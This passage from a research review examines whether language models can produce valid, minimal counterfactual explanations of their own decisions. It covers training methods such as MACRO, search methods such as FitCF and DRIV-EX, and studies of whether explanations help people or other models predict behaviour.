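The language model provided more options, but they required more changes. Letting it make several changes at each step increased both the number of options and the number of changes they required. The method was also slow. The version with up to three changes took 232 seconds per person, compared with about one second for DiCE. It is unclear how much more useful 75 options are than 21, and DiCE's options differed more from each other. DiCE may be better for someone who wants a short list of manageable goals.

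Tabei's results don't show that GLM-5.3 understands what people can change, because the program enforced the rules. They don't show self-knowledge either, because the language model wrote advice about another classifier's decisions. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) does explain a language model's own predictions, which the model makes after seeing labelled examples in its prompt. However, the model doesn't write the advice in that study. A search program finds the actionable, sparse changes by querying the model repeatedly.

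These studies therefore leave open whether a language model can explain its own decision with a change the person could make, include the side effects of that change, or offer several different options that all work. Actionability would be the easiest to test, because a researcher can list which features must stay fixed. Causal consistency is harder, since the researcher must first decide what else a change would affect. To test a diverse set, the researcher would need to check each option separately in a fresh context.

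Semifactuals would need a different scoring system, one that rewards large changes, because a model that said "even if you earned $1 more, I would still refuse" would nearly always be right. A model unsure of its decision boundary could make a semifactual more likely to be valid by staying close to the original, whereas an ordinary counterfactual is more likely to be valid if it moves far away.

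## Can training or search produce counterfactuals that are both valid and close?

Training has made models' counterfactuals somewhat more valid, but hasn't clearly brought them closer to the original text. Search is more dependable, because a program tries many edits on the model and keeps one that works. But it takes more computation per explanation and reveals less about whether the model can identify its own decision boundary.

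### Training on pairs of better and worse edits

Wang and colleagues' method, *MACRO*, is the most direct attempt to remove, through training, the trade-off between making counterfactuals valid and keeping the changes small. They used two tasks in seven languages: the SIB200 topic task, and TAXI1500, where the model identifies which of six themes, such as faith or violence, a Bible verse expresses.

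For each training text, the untrained model writes ten counterfactuals with a rationale-guided prompt. A program then gives each candidate three scores. Here x is the original text, x′ is the candidate, and z is the raw score the model assigns to a label before choosing its answer. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

- flip = 1 if the model gives the target label, and 0 otherwise
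- margin = σ(z_target(x′) − z_original(x′)) if the candidate succeeds, and σ(z_original(x) − z_original(x′)) if it fails
- edit = 1 − edit distance / length of the original

The margin score rewards successful candidates for the target label's lead over the original label, and unsuccessful ones for weakening the original label. The total is a weighted sum in which the flip and edit scores each have a weight of 1 and the margin score has a weight between 0.5 and 2, depending on the model and dataset.

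Suppose the original is a 20-word sentence about a marathon, the target is "politics", and the model gives "sports" a raw score of 6. The table shows three invented candidates, with all weights set to 1.

| Candidate | Flip | Margin | Edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 2 words; "sports" falls to 5 but still wins | 0 | σ(1) = 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Changes 3 words; "politics" leads by 0.1 | 1 | σ(0.1) = 0.52 | 0.85 | 2.37 |
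| Changes 6 words; "politics" leads by 2 | 1 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.70 | 2.58 |

The program pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, so the model learns to prefer the six-word edit to the two-word one. The three-word edit is the closest valid counterfactual of the three, but it scores lower than the six-word edit because it only just crosses the decision boundary. The scoring therefore favours small edits that cross the boundary by a clear margin, even when a smaller edit is also valid.

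If any of the ten candidates is an exact copy of the original, the copy becomes the rejected one in the pair. If none of the candidates changes the model's answer, the program drops the text.

The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. With y₊ as the preferred candidate and y₋ as the rejected one, training reduces the average of this loss:

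loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability the model currently gives a response, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives it. The two are equal at the start, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred edit and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.56 with β = 0.2, the value used in this study. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

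The next table compares trained and untrained models given the same prompt, with results averaged over the seven languages. A counterfactual counts as valid if it changes the answer to any other answer, and similarity is measured by comparing embeddings.

| Model | SIB200: validity | SIB200: similarity | TAXI1500: validity | TAXI1500: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% → 68% | 0.69 → 0.69 | 53% → 60% | 0.62 → 0.68 |
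| Qwen3 4B | 61% → 63% | 0.72 → 0.75 | 57% → 62% | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% → 70% | 0.72 → 0.70 | 50% → 64% | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% → 85% | 0.57 → 0.57 | 75% → 79% | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.55% in validity and 3.13% in similarity. Validity rose by about six percentage points, from 62% to 69%. It also rose in 15 of 18 tests of the two smallest models on languages outside the training set, such as Greek, Hindi and Thai.

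Much of the gain in validity doesn't depend on pairing preferred candidates with rejected ones. When the researchers trained the models only to imitate the preferred candidates, average validity reached 68%, but similarity to the original was slightly lower than with the untrained models. The rejected candidates mainly helped to keep the edits small.

### Has the trade-off gone?

Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to prompts that do too little to keep edits small, and conclude that their method largely mitigates it. Their results show validity improving with little or no loss of similarity, but support the rest of the claim less strongly.

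About three in ten counterfactuals from the trained models still don't change the answer. The headline figure also counts changes to the wrong label, although the training rewards only changes to the target. Averaged over all models, languages and datasets, the share that reached the target rose from 49% before training to 54% after. This stricter figure is more informative because some of the models are poor classifiers, and erratic answers inflate the headline figure. Qwen3 8B, for example, got only 29% of the Bible verses right before training.

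The evidence on closeness is also mixed. The average edit distance, as a share of the original's length, rose from 0.50 to 0.52. Edits became longer in Chinese for every model on both datasets, while the average for the other six languages hardly changed. In the method's favour, training cut the rate of copying the original by 58%. Copies have an edit distance of zero, so the trained models roughly matched the untrained ones on closeness with fewer copies to lower their average. But the drop in copying also means that some of the gain in validity came from models making any edit at all, rather than from better knowledge of where their answers change.

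None of these measures shows how far a counterfactual lies from the nearest valid one. In one published English example, researchers hope for early detection of cancer, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in patients in poor countries. Qwen3 8B classified the sentence as science, and the edits move it towards travel. The trained model replaced the researchers with travellers and wrote "early discovery of destinations, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria to tourists". This changed the classification to "health", which counts as a success under the looser measure. The untrained model produced the same change by replacing only "patients" with "travelers".

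The researchers' own tests with parts of the score removed suggest that the trade-off remains. The table gives the averages for Qwen3 8B on SIB200.

| Scores used in training | Validity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 70% | 0.70 |
| Without flip | 60% | 0.71 |
| Without margin | 63% | 0.70 |
| Without edit | 90% | 0.41 |

Removing the edit score made the model go back to large rewrites that were usually valid, while removing the flip score led to slightly smaller changes that were valid less often. Changing the scores therefore still involves a tradeoff between validity and closeness, although the trained models achieve a somewhat better combination of the two than the untrained ones. The same tradeoff appears between models, since Gemma 3 12B had the highest validity and the lowest similarity both before and after training.

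### Training a model to find the word that matters

Another way to separate validity from closeness is to fix the size of the edit. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, allowed only one word per explanation. They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, in the three styles that Madsen and colleagues tested: naming the important word, blacking it out, or changing it to get a different answer.

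To build the training examples, they blacked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

influence of word w = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without w)

Doi and colleagues used the most influential word as the target answer for the naming style, and the text with that word blacked out as the target answer for the redaction style. For a counterfactual, they asked the model to fill the gap with a word that would produce its second most likely label. "I hate waking up early" might become "I love waking up early". Many of these counterfactuals failed to change the model's answer. On tweets, only 44% of those made for the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded, compared with 34% of those it wrote unaided. They kept the failures in the training data, so the model learned from explanations that were better than its own but often invalid.

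The table shows the validity of one-word counterfactuals before and after training on the same task.

| Model | Tweet sentiment | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 17% → 24% | 8% → 17% | 9% → 25% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Across all three styles, scores rose in 15 of 18 cases. The researchers scored only explanations that changed exactly one word, so longer edits can't explain the rise. In this respect the study is better evidence than *MACRO* that training can improve validity at a given distance. Training on the tasks' correct labels, without explanations, usually left scores unchanged or lowered them. Even after training on explanations, most one-word counterfactuals failed, and many texts may have no one-word change that would alter the answer.

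The gains carried over between styles. For example, a model trained only to name the most important word in a tweet also got better at writing counterfactuals. This makes sense if the model learned which words affect its answers, since every style in the study starts from the same word.

Models improved much less on tasks they hadn't trained on. Those that had learned to name important words in tweets gained 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. Models trained to write counterfactuals did poorly on new tasks. When Doi and colleagues let the models edit any number of words, the larger model still did better on tweets than before training (50% against 35%), but the smaller one did slightly worse.

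They argue that the models didn't just learn the same trick for every task, because the words the models chose varied, including "hate" and "not" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. But a person would guess these words too, so better imitation of people could account for much of the improvement.

### Does training change the decisions being explained?

Training a model to explain itself changes the same weights that produce its ordinary answers, so it may also move the decision boundary that the explanations describe. A counterfactual that is valid for the trained model may not be valid for the model as it was before training.

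Wang and colleagues recognise this risk and compare each model's accuracy before and after training. Accuracy changed little on SIB200, and on the Bible verses it rose from 34% to 36% for Qwen3 4B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen3 8B. They conclude that training preserved the boundary and in places refined it. Accuracy can't establish that, because a model could change its answer on many texts and still get the same number right, and a rise in accuracy means that at least some answers changed. They also measured accuracy on the original texts, whereas the part of the boundary that matters lies between those texts and the edited ones. A better check would be to give the trained model's counterfactuals to the untrained model and see how many are still valid.

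The one-word study has clearer signs that training changed the model's classifications. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their figures include large drops. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to name important words lowered its accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53%, and training it to write counterfactuals lowered it to 63%. The share of its counterfactuals that were valid nearly tripled on the same task, but some of that improvement may have come from its classifications becoming less stable. The larger model's results are more encouraging, since the valid share of its counterfactuals on news topics rose from 5% to 42% while its accuracy stayed at 82%.

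Researchers can limit how much training changes a model's behaviour by penalising the change. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B to state how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint about the right option, were missing. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training. One version of the training also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers. With the penalty, behaviour drifted less but still drifted. Where behaviour before and after training differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the model before training better than the model after it.

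This is encouraging for training in general, because explanations can apparently adapt to a small drift. But DPO as used in *MACRO* has no such penalty on classification. It compares the model with the frozen copy only on the counterfactuals the model writes, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the model's classifications from changing.

### Searching for an edit that works

The simplest search is to ask for several counterfactuals and test each one, as Randl and colleagues proposed. For 92% of the texts in the *MACRO* training data, at least one of the untrained model's ten candidates changed that model's answer. After training, a single reply succeeded on 69% of test texts. The two figures come from different texts, and ten tries require ten times as much writing and ten extra classifications. But a user who can accept the extra computation may not need the training. The other 8% of training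 texts were probably much harder, so further tries would help less.

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses search to prepare the prompt rather than to check the reply. It addresses a weakness of rationale-guided prompting. When asked to list the important words in news articles, Llama 3 8B included words that weren't in the article 64.5% of the time. *FITCF* instead takes the important words from a separate BERT classifier. It has the language model write counterfactuals for a few typical texts, discards those that don't change BERT's answer, and puts the rest into the prompt as worked examples. The language model then writes a counterfactual for the new text and classifies the result itself.

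With guided prompting, 93.5% of Llama 3 8B's counterfactuals for news articles were valid, and their average edit distance was 0.61. With FitCF, 94% to 96% were valid, depending on how the program chose the words important to BERT, and the distance fell to about 0.2. Across three models and two datasets, FitCF raised validity and reduced edit distance in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen 2.5 72B on news, validity rose from 21.5% to between 39% and 77%, but the edits also grew. The version with 77% validity had a distance of 0.99, or almost as many edits as the article had words.

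The worked examples seem to matter more than what BERT contributes. For Qwen 2.5 72B on news, leaving out the important words or the check on the examples lowered validity by five percentage points or less in three of the four versions of the method. Using five examples instead of ten cut validity from around 40% to between 14% and 18%. The examples may have made it clearer what kind of edit the researchers wanted, which would suggest that some earlier failures came more from vague instructions than from a lack of self-knowledge.

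Someone with access to a model's internals can search more directly. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) studied language models that plan lane changes from a written description of the traffic in *DRIV-EX*. They looked for small changes to a scene that turn a safe decision into a dangerous one. In their main example, the planner stays in its lane while a car approaches from the left rear. When the description places that car at the left front instead, the planner pulls out and causes a collision.

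Their program runs 15 rounds of the following steps:

1. It represents each word of the description as a list of numbers, an embedding.
2. It calculates how to adjust those numbers to make the dangerous decision more likely.
3. It has a language model rewrite the description, favouring words close to both the adjusted numbers and the original text.
4. It gives the new description to the planner and records the decision.

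The rewriting step is needed because the adjusted numbers rarely correspond to sensible text. The program returns the valid description most similar to the original or, if none is valid, the one that came closest to being valid. The table compares the program with two general methods for steering text, using a planner based on Llama 3. The similarity score is based on the embeddings of the words, and the last column gives the share of outputs that passed the researchers' combined test of decision, fluency and similarity.

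| Method | Decision changed as intended | Similarity | Passed the combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 100% | 93.5 | 33% |
| DAB, adapted to the task | 47% | 98.1 | 41% |
| PEZ, adapted to the task | 97% | 97.8 | 49% |
| DRIV-EX | 64% | 98.3 | 61% |

Even with access to the planner's internals, the search still faced a trade-off between validity and closeness. Adapting DAB to the task brought its descriptions closer to the originals but more than halved its validity. DRIV-EX did best on the combined test, yet it failed to change the decision in over a third of cases. PEZ changed the decision far more often with nearly the same similarity, but its text was less fluent. A search with a limited number of tries can miss a close counterfactual, just as a model's guess can, so the trade-off isn't unique to models that lack self-knowledge, although the search program can detect when it has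 failed.

Similar searches can explain qualities of a model's output as well as single choices. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks for changes to a prompt that would alter the output's political leaning, toxicity or sentiment.

### What the methods cost, and whether the model is still explaining itself

Training concentrates the cost at the start, while search repeats it for every explanation.

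| Method | Work in advance | Work per explanation | Tested on the model before anyone relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACRO | ten candidates per training text, then 23 to 72 minutes of training on one GPU | one reply | no |
| One-word training | about 29 or 43 GPU-hours, depending on the model | one reply | no |
| FitCF | a trained BERT classifier and a set of worked examples | BERT's important words and one reply | no, only the examples, and on BERT |
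| Repeated sampling | none | several replies and a test of each | yes |
| DRIV-EX | none | 15 rounds, with access to the model's internals | yes |

The last column matters most to someone who will act on the explanation. A rejected applicant with a tested counterfactual knows that the model would have approved that exact application, whereas an untested counterfactual, even from a trained model, has only some probability of being valid.

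Search makes a counterfactual less of an explanation by the model of itself. With repeated sampling, the model still writes the counterfactual. FitCF adds hints from another model about what influenced that other model's output. In DRIV-EX, the planner doesn't explain anything, because a program works out the direction of the change from the planner's internals and the planner's untuned base version writes the text. This needn't matter to an engineer checking a driving system for dangerous errors, since the counterfactual is equally true however it was found.

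Training could in principle provide evidence of self-knowledge, because the trained model has to answer without testing anything. A demanding experiment would train a model in this way on Mayne and colleagues' income data, then ask it for the smallest changes on their house-price data, where researchers can calculate excess distance. A model that had only learned what usually raises a predicted income would improve little on the house-price data. Doi and colleagues found that counterfactual training transferred poorly to new tasks, which suggests that this is the more likely result, though their models were small and old.

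## Can people, or the model itself, predict which changes would alter its answer?

Even a valid counterfactual shows how the model answers only one other input. A clinician who learns that a blood pressure of 110 would have led to "low risk" will probably assume that 105 would have too, and may expect the same for the next patient with a similar record. The validity check doesn't test either of these assumptions.

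### When a larger change undoes the effect

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when such assumptions fail. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the bank would still approve her with a higher income and that being two years older wouldn't matter. She would also expect a balance of $15,000 to work at least as well as $14,000.

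Whether she is right depends on the classifier. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and can have a jagged decision boundary. Their counterfactual raises a person's working hours, which changes the classifier's answer, but raising them further changes it back.

They call a counterfactual stable if the classifier gives the target answer throughout some box of inputs around it. A counterfactual is stable around the original input if the same change would work for everyone in a box around that person. They prove that a counterfactual with neither property gives no reliable information about how the classifier treats other inputs, even if larger changes in the same direction would also work. Roughly, this is because a single point and a line leading away from it take up no space, so the classifier could give any answer everywhere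 else.

They propose an explanation card that states these limits. In one example, a classifier trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings. The card recommends saving at least 100 marks. It also says that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision.

Writing such a card requires access to the classifier's decision boundary, and nobody has that for a language model that reads free text. A researcher could still test some larger changes, and some unrelated ones, in fresh contexts. Larger changes will obviously fail in some tasks, such as the earlier jelly-bean problem, where 3.5 pounds would give the target answer but 4 pounds would not.

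### Measuring what an explanation helps someone predict

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered inputs. A person sees an input, the model's answer and its explanation, then either predicts the answer to a new input or decides that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Chen and colleagues want explanations to be general, meaning that they apply to new inputs, and precise, meaning that the predictions people draw from them are correct.

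The model chooses the altered input in the validity check, while someone else chooses it in a simulatability test. A stock rewrite such as "This is a wonderful film" can pass the validity check but wouldn't help anyone predict the model's answer for a mixed review.

People can often predict an answer without any explanation, so later studies measure the improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines two predictions:

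- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the person or model making the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, e is the explanation and x′ is the altered input. The explanation is useful if the second prediction is correct more often than the first.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used language models as the predictors and found that explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Once models reached a modest level of ability, larger ones didn't reliably write more useful explanations.

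### People gained confidence but little accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two-stage test with 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that requires some background knowledge, such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins. They then guessed its answer to a follow-up question, such as whether the swap would work if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the second stage, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

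With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because everyone did the stage with explanations second.

The results also depended on how the researchers altered the question. When they added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they added a condition intended to reverse the answer, as in the Oscars example, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. People were worst at predicting the answers to these questions, which are the closest in the study to counterfactual explanations.

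The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that also settles the follow-up question. But a convincing detail could mislead volunteers. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth report much larger gains when language models made the predictions, about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to guess every time. The table shows the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with follow-up questions that GPT-4 also wrote.

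| Predictor | Share of questions it guessed | Accuracy when it guessed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% → 91% | 84% → 88% | 48% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% → 92% | 86% → 88% | 66% → 81% |

Overall accuracy is the product of the other two columns. If GPT-3.5 had guessed more often without its guesses becoming more accurate, its overall accuracy would still have reached 77%. Nearly nine-tenths of its gain therefore came from guessing more often, and the same is true of GPT-4.1. The explanations seem to have affected the language models much as they affected people, making them more confident without making their guesses much more accurate.

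### Finding out what drives a surprising answer

Both of these studies start with an explanation and test whether it helps. *Would this change your answer?* starts with a surprising answer and looks for its cause by experiment. Its automated system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
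2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model rates how well these experiments support the explanation that Opus proposes.

A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. The parameter names had apparently misled Gemma about what the function does.

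The researchers turn individual experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They don't treat Opus's explanations as true, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between, which makes the test easier.

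Another model then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 on 1,294 claims about Gemma, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.82. The researchers also test whether giving the predicting model another source of explanation raises its score. They tried three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, falling from 0.79 to 0.65 with one of them.

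A capable outside reader can therefore often predict which edits matter without any explanation from the model. This sets a demanding standard for self-explanations, which have to give such a reader information they couldn't get from the conversation alone.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B to predict their own behaviour. Each model trained on more than 36,000 examples, in which it received a claim about an edit after one of its own responses and had to answer yes or no. On new claims, both improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score, including on conversations from a source they hadn't trained on.

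The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. One set of prompts asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and included the user's opinion. The other contained exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's view of the right answer. The model had to predict whether its answer would have been different without the hint. Its answer agreed with the hint in every case, so the agreement alone didn't show whether the hint had affected the answer.

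The table gives accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. Half the hints had changed the model's answer, so always giving the same reply would score 50%.

| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

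The training carried over in all four cases, but unevenly. Before training, the smaller model almost always said that the hint had mattered, while the larger one usually said that it hadn't. After training, the larger model still said yes too rarely, and recognised only 11% of the user opinions that had changed its answer. The researchers note that it ranked cases better than its yes-or-no accuracy suggests.

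This improvement need not involve any special self-knowledge. To test for such knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Li, Guo and colleagues had found such an advantage for the same two models with planted hints, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). It is unclear why the results differ.

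Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The training examples listed the causes of a behaviour and prompt edits that demonstrated them, so the models were learning to propose counterfactuals. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest models less accurate. The researchers attribute this to confident, specific counterfactuals in the explanations, which were often wrong. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found gains, perhaps because its explanations concerned classifications of tabular data rather than odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

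### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, studied whether a model's explanation mentions a piece of inserted text only when that text changed the answer. In one example, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting the word "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention it.

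They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions it:

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The score is the correlation between I and M over a dataset. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets no credit. The insertions were either single words or opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer. The table shows scores before and after training on the same type of insertion.

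| Insertion | Model | Datasets used in training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Single word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

On new datasets, the training worked for opinions but hardly at all for single words. This could be because the model could do well on opinions by following a simple rule: mention the teacher whenever its answer matched the teacher's. The inserted opinions always favoured a wrong answer, and the model had its own answer available when it wrote the explanation, so the rule could work even if the model couldn't predict what it would have answered without the opinion. No such rule exists for a word like "secretly". Only the questions were new for opinions, because the opinions used the same few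 phrases in every dataset.

Training on one type of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. On the original datasets, the largest gain brought Llama's score to 0.18. The paper's text describes this model as trained on single words and tested on opinions, but its results table shows training on opinions and testing on single words.

An explanation can also mention an inserted word without saying how it affected the answer. In one question, inserting the meaningless word "tutorially" into an answer option made Llama choose a different option. After training, its explanation included the phrase "in a tutorially organized fashion" but didn't identify the word as the reason for its choice. The explanation still received full credit because it was scored only on whether the word appeared. Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they recorded which insertions changed the models'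 answers before training, so some of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions.

A separate experiment trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen learned to do this for single words on familiar datasets, with a correlation of 0.55, but not on new ones. Even after this training, the models' explanations of their answers didn't mention these influences, and often said that the inserted word had made no difference.

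A stated rule can give a reader more information than a single counterfactual because it covers many inputs. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for describing how it handles a type of request in a way that matched its actual responses. Another model's accuracy at predicting Llama's refusals from these descriptions rose from 36% to 92%. These rules cover broad categories, such as requests that encourage hate speech, and don't identify the smallest change to a request that would alter the response.

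### From predicting an edit to finding the smallest one

In the reasoning traces that Mayne and colleagues read, the models didn't predict the effects of their edits. Being able to do so wouldn't be enough to find the smallest edit that works, because a model also has to think of the right candidates and compare their distances from the original, and errors add up over a search.

Suppose a model considers edits from the smallest to the largest and stops at the first one that it expects to work. The first nine would fail and the tenth would succeed. Suppose also that the model wrongly accepts 9% of edits that fail and correctly accepts 82% of those that work, which were Qwen3 8B's rates for user opinions after training. If its errors are independent, the chance that it chooses the tenth edit is:

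0.91⁹ × 0.82 = 0.35

It would stop too early, at an edit that doesn't work, in 57% of cases. Real searches could be harder because edits near the decision boundary are probably the most difficult to judge, and the CHIVE claims leave out edits with intermediate effects.

Models might still give better counterfactuals if they could predict their own behaviour better. Madsen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model with a better picture of its own behaviour might explain itself better, but they left the idea for future work. The training studies here don't settle the question either, because none of them had the trained models propose the smallest change that would alter an answer and then ran the validity check on it.
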